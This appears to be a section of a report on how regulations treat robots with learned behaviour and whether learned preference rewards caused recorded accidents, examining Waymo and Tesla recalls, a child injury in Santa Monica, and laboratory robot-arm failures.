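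IEC 80601-2-78 sets safety requirements for medical robots, including exoskeletons, that rehabilitate patients or compensate for lost movement. Manufacturers also use IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software, which requires them to analyse each change for new hazards and test the changed software. Retraining a policy is such a change, but a wearer who picks a different gait from an approved library is only changing a setting.

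The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, deals with learned behaviour more explicitly. For systems with "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the system develops in the intended way. The system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

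The regulation requires an independent body to assess any self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function. A learned network that determines when a person is too close has a safety function, but a policy for folding shirts does not if a separate system stops the arm. The regulation's definitions don't settle whether a policy trained offline and then frozen counts as self-evolving. An exoskeleton that keeps adjusting itself during use fits the description more easily. Anyone who later makes an unplanned change that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs new safeguards, takes on the manufacturer's duties.

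In the United States, the maker of a medical device must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, the maker can instead ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. In guidance for AI software finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan describe each change, explain how the maker will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. A change can apply to every device or differ between patients. An exoskeleton maker could therefore seek permission to retrain a policy regularly, or to fit it to each wearer, as long as the device keeps its intended use and each version passes the tests in the plan.

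The maker has to set the criteria for passing those tests beforehand, and they could include a statistical test like POSTPI's. An exoskeleton would need other tests too, because a wearer may prefer a gait that makes falls more likely.

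## Recorded accidents and whether learned preferences caused them

Among robots, cars have the most public accident information, because US manufacturers must report recalls and certain crashes. This section covers six vehicle recalls by Waymo and Tesla, one crash under federal investigation and California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving. None of the published explanations for these events involves a learned preference. The section does not cover injury reports for powered exoskeletons or public databases of AI incidents, which may include an accident caused by a learned preference.

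### What would make a preference the cause

Suppose a driverless car enters a lane closed for roadworks. To blame a learned preference, an investigator would have to show that:

- the maker trained the planner in that car on human judgements;
- the reward favoured entering the lane, so that training made the mistake more likely;
- a faulty sensor, a hardware fault or a gap in the training data does not explain the mistake better.

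Evidence on training has to be about the exact software in the car. For example, Waymo's researchers have trained planners on ratings, but their papers don't show what software the company's robotaxis use.

As in the drawer experiments, the reward need not have scored the closed lane above the correct path, so comparing the two scores isn't enough. The investigator needs the planner from before preference training as well as the one from after it, and has to run both many times in a reconstruction of the scene. The share of mistakes due to the training is then

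share = (rate after − rate before) / rate after

If the older planner enters the closed lane in 20 of 10,000 runs and the newer one in 60, the training caused 40 / 60, or 67 per cent, of the newer planner's entries, assuming it never prevented an entry that would otherwise have happened. A third planner, trained with an uninformative reward, would again be a useful control.

Comparing the learned reward with the true one by the same formula suggests that the learned reward caused about 59 per cent of the wrong-drawer failures on the physical arm. With 120 trials for each reward, the share could be anywhere from about 23 to 78 per cent. So even a controlled experiment with the right comparison can give only the probability that the learned reward caused a particular failure.

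The reconstruction also helps investigate gaps in the data. If the older planner makes the mistake just as often, preference training didn't cause it, and the reason may be too few recordings of traffic cones. If only the newer planner makes it, the reward model may have had too few examples with cones. The accident would then have two causes, the gap in the data and a reward that trained the planner to repeat the mistake.

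### What the forms record

When a company recalls a vehicle in the United States, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The form has spaces for the defect, the danger, the cause, the part and its supplier, the sequence of events and the remedy, but none for how software was trained, on what data or on whose judgements.

The recall form is better suited to mechanical faults, such as a cracked brake hose, than to faults in a planner. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which concerns robotaxis that drove into freeway construction zones, Waymo named its whole fifth-generation driving system as the faulty component. That system does everything from recognising cones to choosing a path. Waymo left the field for the cause blank in both the version it sent to NHTSA on June 17 and this one, dated July 2.

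Under an order first issued in 2021, NHTSA requires named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use. According to NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*, the reports have had separate entries for the hardware and software versions since 2023. An investigator can use the version number to identify which software to ask about, but can learn how it was trained only from the maker's own records.

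The lack of a named case is therefore weak evidence that learned preferences have caused no accidents. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a learned preference caused a particular accident, and that the maker would mention this in only one filing in 100 if it were true. If the maker files a report without mentioning it, the chance falls only to 9.9 per cent.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

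Waymo's construction-zone filing lists six times in April 2026 when its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo stopped its freeway service and told the public only that it needed to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software", as FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported. It began installing new software on June 16 and returned to freeways starting June 25.

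The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 10, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic on a freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove, among other things, that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can resume the rides. The DMV acted because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, so it didn't need to know how the planner had learned.

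In its summer filing, Waymo attributes the behaviour to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or to failing to recognise the construction zone. A car that recognises the closure and enters anyway has ranked something else above it, whereas one that doesn't recognise the cones as a closure will drive through them however its planner ranks the options. Because Waymo wrote "and/or", it is unclear how often each fault occurred.

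If the car's software logged a 3 per cent probability that the lane was closed, it failed to recognise the closure. If it logged 97 per cent, it recognised the closure but ranked its possible actions wrongly. That ranking could have come from a formula written by engineers, from imitating human drivers or from a learned reward, and Waymo has not said which of these its planner uses.

Waymo's summer update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its procedures for planned roadworks and made more remote assistance available. Because it made these changes together, even a complete success would not have shown which fault mattered most.

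*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" for the autumn incidents, with a link to the new recall filing. The phrase again covers both faults. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered one three days later.

A hardware fault is unlikely because seven cars made the same mistake in one day. Failed recognition and a gap in the training data both remain plausible. Waymo has published nothing showing that it trained these cars on preferences, so the case for a learned preference fails the first condition, and outsiders can't test the second.

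The car in the police incident may have overtaken the patrol cars because its software put too much weight on making progress, or because the software classified them as ordinary slow traffic, which a car would normally overtake.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It also says, according to Rivers, that its cars are in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A low overall crash rate matters for public safety but doesn't help identify the cause of one kind of mistake.

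### Three more Waymo recalls and an injured child

The fault in Waymo's flood recall is closer to a wrong ranking. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company explains that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. The cars therefore don't miss the water entirely, but they may be unable to tell how deep it is, and slowing down could be a reasonable response to a puddle. The filing gives no cause, and a planner with a hand-written rule for standing water could make the same mistake as one with a learned reward.

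Another recall involved a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The known circumstances suggest that the car lacked information. An officer can change a signal while out of view, and even a planner with sensible preferences would then have only the old instruction.

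Waymo's recall over school buses involved events such as one in September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. The cause initially looked easier to trace, because the recall covered only software from the August 20 release up to, but not including, the November 5 release (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*). If a fault appears with one release and disappears with another, engineers can look for the cause among the changes between them.

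But Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. Either the update missed some situations or the fault didn't start with the August release. So the dates in a recall don't identify which change caused the fault, and even if a recalled version included preference training, that wouldn't prove the training was responsible.

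In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off. Waymo reported minor injuries. The SUV is an obvious explanation, because a planner can't react to a child its sensors can't detect.

A hidden child and a learned preference could still both contribute to a crash, because a planner also chooses how fast to pass parked cars. Take an invented case in which a child steps out 9 metres ahead of a car that needs 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

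distance = 0.3 × speed + speed² / (2 × 7)

At 8 metres per second (29 kilometres an hour), the car stops in 7.0 metres. At 11 metres per second (40 kilometres an hour), it would need 11.9 metres, so it would hit the child at about 6.4 metres per second. If raters had marked down slow driving past parked cars, their ratings could have led the car to drive at the higher speed and hit the child, even with perfect sensors.

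An investigator applying this to the Santa Monica crash would need the car's speed, the moment the child came into view, and evidence that preference training had raised the speed the planner chose. The published notice shows that a car injured a child, but it contains no evidence that a learned preference contributed.

### Tesla's rolling stops

By contrast, Tesla explained the cause of its January 2022 recall. Some cars with its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software could roll at up to 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) an hour through junctions with stop signs on every side. Claims Journal (2022) reported that this appeared to break state laws, and that drivers had to opt in to a mode called "Assertive".

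NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes, in its entry for the cause, a function "designed" to let the car go through a junction without a full stop. The function worked only when seven conditions were met. For instance, the driver had to have enabled it in the profile settings, the car had to detect no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop.

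The driver's preference played a part in that someone chose a bolder driving profile, but that choice is not a preference label. Tesla doesn't describe the behaviour as learned from people's judgements. The company designed the unlawful behaviour and offered it as an option, so an assertive car breaking the law is not, by itself, evidence of a badly learned reward.

The design also made the behaviour easy to remove. Tesla decided on the recall on January 20, 2022, and planned to disable the function on 53,822 vehicles with a software update in early February. It knew of no collisions or injuries. If a planner had learned rolling stops from raters who disliked hesitation, engineers would have had no list of conditions to read and no single function to switch off. They would have had to retrain the planner and test it at many junctions, or add a fixed rule that made every car stop. Such a rule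 would also have prevented Tesla's problem if no driving profile could override it. Some researchers place similar hard constraints on a passenger's choices.

### What an exoskeleton report would need

None of the events above involves an exoskeleton. If a wearer fell and blamed a setting chosen from their preferences, the cause could be easier to establish than with a neural planner, at least if the device adjusts only a few settings. An investigator could check the device's log for the step length or push in use at the time, the wearer's earlier answers, and the setting from which the search started.

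An investigator could then check whether those answers had moved the device towards the setting in use, and whether a fall would have been less likely with the starting setting. They would also have to consider other possible causes, such as a loose strap, a motor fault, a slippery floor or a sudden lean by the wearer. A report that a person fell while using a powered exoskeleton would be sound evidence of an injury, but it would not show what caused it.

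If the investigation shows that the wearer's answers led to a dangerous setting within the approved range, the range was also at fault, because every setting in it should be acceptable. The report would have to name both the wearer's preference and the range's limit as causes.

### Why the confirmed cases come from laboratories

Researchers can meet all three conditions because they trained the policy themselves. They have its reward model and earlier versions, and can repeat the same situation dozens of times. In this way, researchers established that a learned reward led an arm to open the wrong drawer, and DeepMind's team traced unwanted behaviour to the "delusions" of its reward models. These mistakes involved furniture and blocks and hurt no one, but they show that learned rewards can misdirect a physical machine.

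Laboratory papers don't show how often this happens. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous movement in 2 per cent of attempts. A team that tests it 20 times, as many of the arm studies did, has a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing the movement. A team that does see it will probably fix the problem and may publish results only for the corrected policy.

Studies of failure have the opposite bias. Luo and colleagues used a partly open upper drawer, which made the wrong action easy. That was a sensible way to study the error, but the error's frequency in their study can't be applied to household robots.

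A small number of trials without injuries is also weak evidence of safety. The final test of the dressing robot had 264 trials. If nobody was hurt, the true injury rate could still be as high as 1.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a robot that dressed someone every morning would injure them about four times a year.

Safety cut-offs hide how bad a failure would have been. The dressing robot stopped at 18 newtons, so a pull that would have peaked at 19 newtons and one that would have reached 60 both end in a stopped trial. If a paper reports only injuries, or only the average length of arm covered, the policies behind those two pulls look equally safe. The number of times the cut-off acted would be more informative. Similarly, when a safety driver takes over a car, nobody learns whether the planner would have corrected itself.

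Makers could recover some of this information without putting anyone at risk. A company that keeps its older planners and reward models can reconstruct each cut-off or takeover in simulation, run each version from that moment, and count how often it causes harm. The results would be only as reliable as the simulator, and simulators do not yet model events like a sleeve catching on a moving arm very well.
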